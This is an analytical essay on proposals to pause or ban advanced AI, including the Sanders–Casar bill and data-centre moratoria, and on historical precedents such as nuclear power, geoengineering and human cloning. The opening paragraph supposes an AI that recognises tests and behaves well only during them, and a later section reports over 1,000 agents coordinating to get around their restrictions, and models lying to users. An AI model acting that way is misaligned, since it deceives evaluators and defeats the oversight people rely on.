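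More testing would not necessarily help. If a system behaves well in n independent trials, its failure rate in such cases is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. Three million trials without a failure would therefore put the rate below about one in a million. But this assumes that the trials resemble real use, and a system that could recognise tests and behave well only during them would pass all three million.

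Lawmakers could ask for less than proof. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus likes wording by Anthony Aguirre of FLI that would let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority "with high assurance" that they could control them. Marcus (2026) argues in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that such a standard would give companies an incentive to meet it. It is a better condition for lifting a ban than proof, though an official would still have to decide how much assurance is enough.

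A second reason to keep extending a pause is what AI researchers call compute overhang. During a pause on large training runs, chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep finding better methods, so the first companies to restart could make a sudden jump. At the rates given earlier, a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, and a given level of ability needs a third as much computing as it did the year before. What a fixed budget can achieve therefore grows by a factor of 1.49 × 3, or about 4.5, each year, and by about 3 million over ten years. A real pause would slow both trends, because researchers could not test new methods at full scale and chipmakers would have fewer customers. But if only the chip trend continued at its earlier rate, the factor after ten years would still be 54.

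Barnett expects governments to see this jump coming and extend the pause to avoid it, which would make the eventual jump larger. They could instead raise the limit on training gradually. If they doubled the permitted computing every year after a ten-year pause, while chips continued to improve by 49% a year, the limit would catch up after

ln(54) / ln(2/1.49) = 3.99 / 0.294 = 13.6 years

So even an orderly exit could take longer than the pause itself. The overhang also makes a pause harder to enforce, because more people can afford to break it each year. Barnett therefore doubts that a pause could last more than a few decades without something like a global police state.

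The people who support a pause may also want different things from it. Barnett worries that people with other aims, such as protecting jobs, could take over a pause meant for safety research. This already seems to be happening. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both oppose new data centres. Voters who supported a pause to protect their jobs would have no reason to change their minds if researchers solved alignment. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that when to lift it would become a culture war issue with little connection to the state of safety research.

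David Manheim, who favoured a pause in the same debate, accepted that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that a policy would stay in place indefinitely after people had agreed it was irrelevant. He also thought most people who were pessimistic about alignment would respond to evidence that a particular system was safe. AI companies would also press for an end to the restrictions, and they have far more money and customers than anyone who wanted to clone people. Manheim's reply is persuasive if the evidence eventually becomes clear, but less so if experts keep disagreeing.

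### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited that summer's attack on Hugging Face, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked together to get around their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The sponsors also quoted promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their systems outpaced their safeguards, and said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises.

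The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause and a licensing system:

| Provision | Main rule | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody may develop or deploy it | Repeal by Congress |
| Ban on "precursor" traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six traits | Repeal by Congress |
| Pause on advanced AI | Work stops on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | A new Department of AI is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
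| Charters | Companies need the department's permission to build or sell advanced AI | Repeal by Congress |

All three of Barnett's routes appear in it, since the pause could drag on and the department could later tighten its rules.

The bill's definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between its first summary and the version unveiled on September 23. The summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would have covered AGI. The later version requires a system to exceed human cognition, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describes the test as beating human performance in most domains or tasks. Even this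 is looser than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system could beat people at most tasks without far exceeding the best of them at nearly everything. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever else it can do.

The clause on precursor traits would probably have more effect, because it could apply immediately. These are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The list starts with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and it includes deceiving people, hacking into computers and helping to design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the clause would outlaw systems already in use, since the bill's sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The argument is persuasive,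 and deception alone may be enough to outlaw those systems, because current models sometimes lie to users. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. But the most capable models, which seem most likely to produce those breakthroughs, are also the most likely to have a forbidden trait.

This clause would also rule out much of what counts as transformative AI. The first kind of system in Karnofsky's detailed definition, one that could do everything human scientists do, could also do AI research. The ban covers possession and internal use, so a company could not build such a system and keep it on its own servers. Specialized systems could still transform the economy if none of them had a listed trait.

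The temporary pause would start at once. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times as high as the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but Grok 4's training used about 50 times the pause's threshold. The condition for ending the pause could let a determined minority opposed to AI prolong it without ever voting to extend it, because the Senate has to confirm the head of any cabinet department and Congress has to fund the department. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and obtain approval before releasing it. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the department's secretary could change the threshold as technology advanced and would have complete access to the companies' data centres.

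People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", and employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, careful companies might stay well below the legal limit.

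### The bill's prospects

Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. The Democrats then won the midterm elections in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day one". The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Wilkins is unsure whether moderate Democrats will support it. President Trump opposes such limits and could veto them until his term ends in January 2029, though a two-thirds vote in both chambers would override him.

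A narrower version may have a better chance of passing. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems, and hopes that some Republicans would vote for it. In an interview that Reason cites, he said the restriction should last "until we have better control on the situation". That condition also has no date and leaves open who would decide that people had enough control.

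Marcus supports an AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He adds that only an act of Congress could undo the ban. That would make the ban hard to lift by mistake, but far from permanent. If the chance of repeal were 3% each year, the ban would have about a 5% chance of lasting a century.

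### Britain and the data centres

A British bill would forbid anyone to develop superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, treats it and the American bill as part of the same movement. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the British bill's sponsor presented it as a matter of sovereignty and described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Andrea Miotti's group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. If enough countries passed them, AI development could end without a treaty. A ban in Britain alone would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work to California.

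Other restrictions apply to buildings. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, halted new data centres for a year after residents objected to a planned one, and other American towns and counties have adopted moratoria of their own. Local campaigns usually concern electricity, water and noise, so progress in AI safety would not end them. Together they might slow AI a little. If the capacity added each year grows 2.5-fold, as the computing power of the chips sold has done, even the 30% loss that UBS analysts thought possible for 2028 would set it back by only

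ln(1/0.7) / ln(2.5) = 0.357 / 0.916 = 0.39 years

or about five months. Companies can also build in another county.

Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres in March 2026, with support from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors said it would buy time to write strong federal safeguards. The bill would stop work on large AI data centres, including upgrades, until Congress passed new laws. Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* lists four requirements for those laws: safety reviews, protection for workers, approval by local communities, and environmental safeguards. If each had an even chance of passing within a decade, independently of the others, the chance that the moratorium ended by then would be 0.5⁴, or about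 6%. Congress could improve the odds by passing them as one package, but it has so far struggled to agree on much milder rules. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that a moratorium would slow critical services and destroy hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs.

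### The laws already in force

No law in force in the United States comes close to these proposals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws let companies keep training larger models. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission restrict a model's access to the European market, but a company could still train that model and sell it elsewhere.

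Disclosure laws could still start a ratchet, because each incident report gives legislators a reason to ask for stricter rules. So far there has been pressure both for and against stricter regulation. In September 2026 California's governor ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. That month all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators just for AI, according to the news site Forkast.

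Legislators can also write a law to lapse by default. Senator Josh Hawley's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers to submit their most powerful models for federal testing and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, whereas the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill would continue until Congress voted to end it.

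### Work that moves abroad

The usual reply to all these proposals is that national rules drive AI development to other countries. Barnett compares countries that would host it to tax havens. Governments would like to keep taxes on capital high, but any country that lowers its rate attracts money from the rest, so tax havens have survived repeated attempts to abolish them. He thinks the rewards for hosting advanced AI would be much larger than those for being a tax haven.

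Belrose described how AI research might move to countries without a pause. The least cautious researchers would join companies there, some working remotely from home, and illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad. Governments outside the pause would invest more to take advantage of it. As those countries caught up, politicians in the pausing countries would face growing pressure to lift the pause quickly, which would make a gradual exit harder.

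Suppose American laboratories account for four-fifths of a 5% yearly chance of building transformative AI. If a lasting American ban ended their work and none of it moved abroad, the chance would fall to 1% a year and the average wait would rise from 20 years to 100. If half of the work restarted abroad, the chance would be 3% a year and the average wait about 33 years. With the usual 0.1% yearly risk that civilization ends, the chance that transformative AI is never built would be 9% if none of the work moved and 3% if half of it did, compared with 2% without a ban.

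Supporters of these bills know about the problem. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, and the data-centre bill would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Because American companies design most of the best AI chips, such controls could slow other countries considerably, though China is building its own supply chain. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both expressed support for slowing down if others did the same.

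Separate national rules would stop AI everywhere only if every country that could build it kept its restrictions in place. If ten countries could build it and each independently had a 5% chance per year of lifting its restrictions, the chance that at least one did so in any given year would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice, the decisions would probably not be independent. A frightening accident might lead all ten countries to keep their restrictions for decades, but once one country lifted its own, the others would have a strong reason to follow.

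## What abandoned and stalled technologies show

Barnett used human cloning and nuclear power as models for his three routes to a permanent pause. In both cases people gave up something possible, and often valuable, while other science and industry carried on. That counts against the idea that people eventually build whatever is possible and useful. But one country's decision to give up a technology does not prevent others from building it, and several of these halts are now ending.

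AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which focuses on situations where someone could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Jeffrey Heninger, one of the group's researchers, examined nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies.

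### Nuclear power

Rich countries have made very different choices about nuclear power. France turned to it after the 1973 oil crisis, under a plan that parliament never debated, and by 2023 reactors supplied about 70% of its electricity. In the United States the share is about 20%, and no reactor begun there between 1978 and 2013 ever went into service.

American opponents of nuclear power won local fights, starting with one against a plant at Bodega Bay, California, which its owner cancelled in 1964. They built national organizations on these successes but never won a national ban. Federal regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors from the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether activists planned this or whether the regulator had no incentive to keep reactors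 affordable.

To estimate the loss, Heninger supposes that a fifth of American electricity came from reactors instead of coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, and under better rules nuclear power might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. The saving would be

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. If reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would save little money and prevent only about 2,000 deaths. Between 2010 and 2022, gas grew from 24% to 40% of American electricity while coal shrank. Power companies that could burn cheap gas had little reason to push for cheaper reactors, and nobody pays them for the lives that clean air saves.

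The slowdown in building also held back the technology. Manufacturers usually learn by making things, so each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by a roughly constant fraction. If that fraction is 20%, ten doublings cut the cost to 11% of its starting level (0.8¹⁰), but an industry that stops after three only gets to 51%. Reactor costs followed this pattern until about 1970. Engineers then had fewer plants to build and so fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and the high cost became another reason not to build.

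In Germany and Italy, accidents abroad changed public opinion. Germany decided around 2000 to phase out nuclear power slowly, but Angela Merkel's government later reversed that decision. In 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation, but after huge protests Merkel decided to close every German reactor, and the last one shut in April 2023. According to a study Heninger cites, the first half of the closures caused 1,100 deaths a year and added $1.6 billion a year in operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, while avoiding about $0.2 billion a year in waste and accident risk.

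Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 put the cost of that decision at more than €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, soon after Fukushima. In September 2026 the Senate gave final approval to a law that prepares for a return, though Zampano (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, notes that the law does not yet authorize any reactor. Italy kept using nuclear power after it stopped producing it, and Zampano notes that the country became one of Europe's largest consumers of nuclear electricity from its neighbours.

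Other countries are also reconsidering their rejection of nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law that required a phase-out and banned new reactors, and Denmark's parliament ordered a study of nuclear power after a 40-year ban, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*. In April 2026, the Belgian government signed a letter of intent to buy the country's nuclear operations (Turki 2026, *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants*).

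In March 2026, American regulators issued their first commercial reactor construction permit in nearly a decade, for a reactor in Wyoming (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years*, 2026). By November they had issued three permits for advanced designs that year. Three closed American plants are also preparing to restart, according to Larson's *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (2026). Rowe's *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (2026) attributes the new interest in nuclear power to soaring demand for electricity, which power and technology companies are racing to meet.

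The revival of nuclear power is still small. Germany has not reversed its decision to phase it out, and Taiwan completed its own phase-out in 2025, according to the German safety organization GRS. Reactor closures that year offset all the new nuclear capacity added worldwide.

Nuclear power stalled in the West, but the work moved to other countries and continued. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counts 78 gigawatts under construction in 15 countries, half of it in China, compared with 420 gigawatts in operation. Of the reactors started in the past decade, 94% had Chinese or Russian designs. The Western stall probably did slow invention everywhere, since China's new gas-cooled reactor descends from a German one that first ran in 1967.

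### Geoengineering

The form of geoengineering researchers discuss most would use aircraft to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight and cool the planet. No government has tried it, although AI Impacts estimates that it would have a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year and a worldwide benefit of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

Most of the restraint on solar geoengineering research came from scientists themselves, without any law requiring it. Until 2006 publishing on the subject was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published one, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. A norm that depends on a small community can evidently collapse when one respected member breaks it.

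Opposition to geoengineering experiments lasted longer. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and research funders tend to follow their advice. Campaigners fight the few projects that get funded. Researchers at Harvard began planning a balloon experiment in 2015, met resistance from Indigenous and environmental groups when they tried to run a test flight over Sweden, and gave up in 2024. That May, the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to halt a test of a related method, brightening clouds over the sea (American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*). Opponents say nobody has shown the experiments to be safe, but showing this would require experiments.

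Governments had weaker reasons to go ahead than the trillion-dollar worldwide benefit suggests, because much of that benefit would go to people who were not paying for the project. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain around $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself with dikes for the same money or less, and an oil company would roughly break even. Many climate scientists also dispute his view that the project's risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. If a war or a change of government stopped the flights after several decades, the warming they had masked would return within years.

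Private investors now see a way to make money. Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, has raised $75 million since 2023 and published a design that uses tiny specks of silica (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). It hopes to win government contracts and be able to deploy by the end of the decade, according to the information service SRM360. It planned tests for as early as April 2026 that would draw stratospheric air into a modified jet rather than release particles outside. The company seems to have run some outdoor experiments, but SRM360's *Stardust* lists their dates and location as undisclosed.

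Some of the scientific resistance is also weakening. Climate scientists at the University of Leeds began working with the company in early 2026 to model the effects of different particles (University of Leeds' *Scientific advisory for Solar Radiation Modification*). But Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering. Nobody has yet used the method on a scale that would affect the climate, more than 50 years after scientists first proposed it and 20 years after Crutzen broke the taboo.

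### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, thousands of volunteers receive a vaccine or a placebo, and researchers wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose a smaller number of vaccinated volunteers to the disease, which can show in two months whether the vaccine works. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in challenge trials. The first COVID challenge trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

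AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought the vaccines forward by two months. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months, so two average months come to

(2/25) × $10–22 trillion = $0.8–1.8 trillion

and about 100,000 American deaths. Heninger also compares death rates before and after vaccination, which gives only 20,000 deaths. A bolder plan would have exposed volunteers to people who were already sick, saving six months, though he calls this very speculative.

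Even the two-month estimate looks optimistic, because it assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. Heninger also says that preparation takes at least eight months, since researchers have to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have lasted until November, when Pfizer announced its results. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another study that estimates a saving of one to eight months, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

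The people who could have approved the vaccine trials had little reason to. In the United States, ethics committees called institutional review boards must approve research on human subjects. Congress created the system in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board can expect public disgrace if it approves a trial in which a volunteer dies, but it gets little credit if a trial succeeds and no blame for the people who die while a vaccine is delayed.

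Review boards never stopped challenge trials altogether. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 diseases. Slowing this method also did not keep companies from developing vaccines in under a year with conventional trials.

### Weapons that states gave up

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, and few treaties forbid a whole technology as plainly. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons left the country little use for germs that were hard to control. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad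 meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

States have kept the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere much better. Fallout was turning up in milk and children's teeth when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up these tests by treaty in 1963. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980, and nobody has held one since. Other countries can detect such a test from thousands of kilometres away, so no state could expect to keep one secret. The treaty also still allowed underground tests, which the signatories used instead to develop new warheads for decades.

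The Soviet programme suggests that a ban on AI research could fail if a small team can hide the work. Large training runs are easier to detect, but that may not be enough to make a ban on them work, since the test ban succeeded partly because its signatories gave up so little.

### Cloned and edited babies

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and dozens of countries soon banned the cloning of human babies. Nobody is known to have cloned one. The method works in primates, but poorly. Researchers in Shanghai reported in 2018 that they had implanted 79 cloned monkey embryos and obtained two healthy infants. Few parents would accept such odds, and couples who want children have safer options. The bans have therefore faced little pressure in 29 years from people who expected to gain by breaking them.

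Editing the genes of embryos might prevent inherited diseases, and the changes would pass to later generations. Scientists widely agreed that it was too early to try this on babies. In November 2018, six years after the invention of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The punishment may have deterred others, but it came after the first edited babies were born.

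By 2025 companies were openly working on editing the genes of human embryos. The American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether this could be made safe, and another, Manhattan Genomics, set out to correct inherited diseases in embryos. In May of that year, three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies.

### Projects that cost too much

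Some technologies stalled mainly because they lost money. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel that only two airlines bought it. The United States had also banned supersonic civilian flights over land in 1973 because of the noise, which removed many of the best routes. President Trump ordered aviation officials to lift that ban in June 2025, a few months after the company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound. Airlines have offered no supersonic service for 23 years, although no law prevented it over the oceans.

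Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent seven enormous fleets across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. The voyages brought prestige and tribute but were very expensive, and later emperors preferred to spend on defending the northern border. China stopped building such fleets, and officials restricted private overseas trade. In 1498 the Portuguese sailor Vasco da Gama reached India by sea, and by the 1510s Portuguese ships were arriving in China. The Ming government was able to abandon ocean exploration because it had no serious rival at sea, but its decision applied only within its own territory.

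### Moratoria that scientists lifted

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. The group feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers around the world complied. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Bacteria with a human gene were making insulin by 1978, and patients could buy it in the 1980s.

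The pause lasted about seven months and ended because scientists found precautions that satisfied most of them, such as using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. It resembles the AI pause that most campaigners want. It worked partly because the field was small, the first products were years away and hardly anyone's income depended on continuing the research.

Later pauses in biology lasted longer than planned or were followed by new ones. In January 2012, researchers who were making bird flu more transmissible between mammals agreed to stop for 60 days but did not resume for a year. The American government stopped funding similar research in October 2014 and lifted that pause in December 2017. President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025.

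Mirror life is a rare case of scientists trying to stop something well before anyone can build it. Most molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life uses only one of the two. A bacterium made from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward such organisms, warned that nobody should create one. They thought it was at least a decade away. Two years of restraint is little evidence that such warnings work, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time.

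### How the sample was chosen

AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for technologies that someone seemed to have resisted. This is a sensible way to learn how technologies get stopped, but it cannot show how often that happens, because it leaves out the technologies that went ahead. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases that Heninger studied and 11 other plausible ones, including airships, fracking and genetically modified crops. Nobody has counted how many technologies of similar value the world has had. Those 14 cases would be 1.4% of the total if there have been 1,000, or 14% if there have been 100.

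The list must also omit some technologies that people dropped too early to leave a trace. The fairest comparison for AI is probably with technologies that frightened many people, which societies have stopped more often than technologies in general. Both points suggest that the true rate is higher than a simple count would give.

The cases are more useful for estimating how long a stop lasts once it has begun. This table includes only stops that held for at least ten years:

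| Stop | Start | Position in late 2026 | Length in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reactors in the United States | 1978 | Ended in 2013 | 35 |
| Nuclear power in Italy | 1987 | Ended in 2026 | 39 |
| New reactors in Belgium | 2003 | Ended in 2025 | 22 |
| Nuclear power in Denmark | 1985 | Continues, under review | 41 |
| Nuclear power in Germany | 2011 | Continues | 15 |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 1980 | Continues | 46 |
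| Cloning of human babies | 1997 | Continues | 29 |
| Supersonic airliners | 2003 | Continues | 23 |

Three of the eight ended, over a total of 250 years. Dividing one by the other gives a hazard rate for the stops themselves:

3 / 250 = 1.2% a year

At that rate, a stop has a 30% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. The estimate rests on only three endings, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.25% to 3.5% a year, which would put the chance of lasting a century between 78% and 3%. Adding the three biological pauses that began in 1974, 2012 and 2014, which all ended within four years, doubles the rate to about 2.4% a year and cuts the chance of lasting a century to just under 10%.

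Hardly any of these stops has lasted much more than fifty years, but this is weaker evidence against long bans than it seems. Governments have regulated technology on this scale only since about the 1960s, so a modern ban could not be much older. The endings are also not independent evidence, since Europe's recent reversals on nuclear power share causes such as energy security and rising demand for electricity. If demand had stayed flat, Italy and Belgium might still have their bans.

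### Whether AI is like these cases

Transformative AI needs to be built only once, by anyone, so the closest precedents are technologies that nobody has ever built. Of the technologies described here, only cloned babies, climate-scale geoengineering and mirror bacteria qualify. Nuclear power, supersonic airliners and biological weapons were all built, and most opposition to nuclear power concerned building more reactors. Parents have little use for cloning, and nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, so geoengineering is the best precedent for a technology that is valuable and feasible but still undone. Even that precedent is imperfect, because a single country would have gained only a small part of the value.

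AI companies can keep much more of the value they create than developers of abandoned or stalled technologies could. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people strongly resisting the temptation to pursue valuable technologies is that it's unclear who would have gained from them. It expected AI developers to capture value more easily than nuclear or geoengineering firms could, and the revenue of companies such as OpenAI suggests that this was right.

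Norms among scientists also worked best when a field was young. A few senior people could keep geoengineering out of the journals because almost nobody had built a career on it. Many thousands of researchers already work on AI, and most organizations use it. AI Impacts has some hope for a different norm, against breaking rules once they exist. No drug company considered infecting volunteers without regulators' permission during the pandemic, because doing so would have destroyed its reputation. Regulators could rely on similar restraint from AI companies only if every country that hosts them treated illegal training as a serious offence.

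An AI regulator would probably face the same lopsided blame as an ethics committee, but its job would be harder. Review boards and nuclear inspectors can recognize what they regulate. A reactor is obvious long before it is finished, whereas a data centre training a new AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so regulators who stop most plants remove most of the danger. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, stopping nine projects out of ten might achieve very little. AI Impacts warns that rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough in that case.

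Restrictions on selling AI might slow its development less than nuclear rules slowed the development of reactors. A reactor company learns by building plants for customers, whereas an AI company can test a model on its own computers and use it for its own research without selling anything. The lost income would matter because training is expensive, but a government or a rich investor could make up the loss. Only restrictions on training would clearly have the same effect as the rules that kept engineers from building reactors.

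Public opinion could still turn quickly. Chernobyl and Fukushima led to bans on nuclear power within a few years, and people reacted more to how frightening the accidents were than to how many died. Air pollution from coal kills far more people than nuclear power and has never provoked a similar reaction. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, yet the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill cited it. A more frightening accident might well produce such laws in several countries at once. After Fukushima, though, France kept its reactors and China went on building new ones.

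## Whether a ban could last for centuries

Hardly any modern technology ban is much more than fifty years old, so past cases cannot show whether a ban on AI could last five hundred years. Matthew Barnett doubts it could, because he expects AI to become so cheap to build that, after a few decades, only a global police state could prevent it. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts case studies, replied in October 2023 that ordinary laws could hold for a long time if progress in AI slowed and each generation still supported them.

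### Falling costs

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett begins with hardware. Suppose an international ban on advanced chips raised the price of computing tenfold. That price has halved every two to three years since 1945. If it kept falling at that pace, cancelling the increase would take

log₂(10) = 3.3 halvings

or 7 to 10 years. After that, people could buy as much computing for their money as they could before the ban.

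Hardware has improved faster than this since Barnett wrote. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, which shortens the wait to just under six years. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which implies the same pace over a longer period.

Better algorithms lower the cost further. Barnett used an estimate from computer vision that the computing needed for a given performance halves every nine months, a 2.5-fold drop each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), in which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. They attribute about threefold a year to algorithms, after allowing for competition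 and cheaper hardware.

Other recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year.

To see what such rates would do to a ban, suppose the first transformative system would cost $5 billion to train, and that the ban fails once somebody can do it for $50,000, because inspectors cannot watch everyone with that much money. The cost then has to fall by a factor of 100,000. If hardware improves by a factor h each year and algorithms by a factor a, the ban fails after

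t = ln(100,000) / ln(h × a) years

| Assumption | h | a | Years until the ban fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's inputs of 2023 | 1.32 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Epoch AI's recent estimates | 1.49 | 10 | 4 |
| Hardware at its recent pace, algorithms stand still | 1.49 | 1 | 29 |
| Both slow to 10% a year | 1.1 | 1.1 | 60 |
| Both slow to 1% a year | 1.01 | 1.01 | 580 |

The dollar figures are illustrative, but they matter much less than the rates. If the cost had to fall by another factor of 1,000 and kept falling at the recent pace, the ban would last less than three years longer.

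Costs cannot fall forever, but judging by the human brain, they could fall a long way. Barnett uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, which is also the limit above which Scher and colleagues would forbid training. Barnett put the price of that much computing at about $1 million in 2023, and at Epoch AI's rate it would now be around $300,000. Current methods are much less efficient than the brain, since DeepSeek-R1 used four times as many operations without reaching AGI. Barnett claims only that training could eventually become that cheap.

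### Money and talent

Heninger replies that these rates come from an industry with enormous budgets. Under a long ban, investors and researchers would move to other fields, and he expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually does not reappear abroad. Moving abroad also does not always protect researchers from prosecution. Sam Bankman-Fried moved his cryptocurrency business to the Bahamas but still stood trial in New York.

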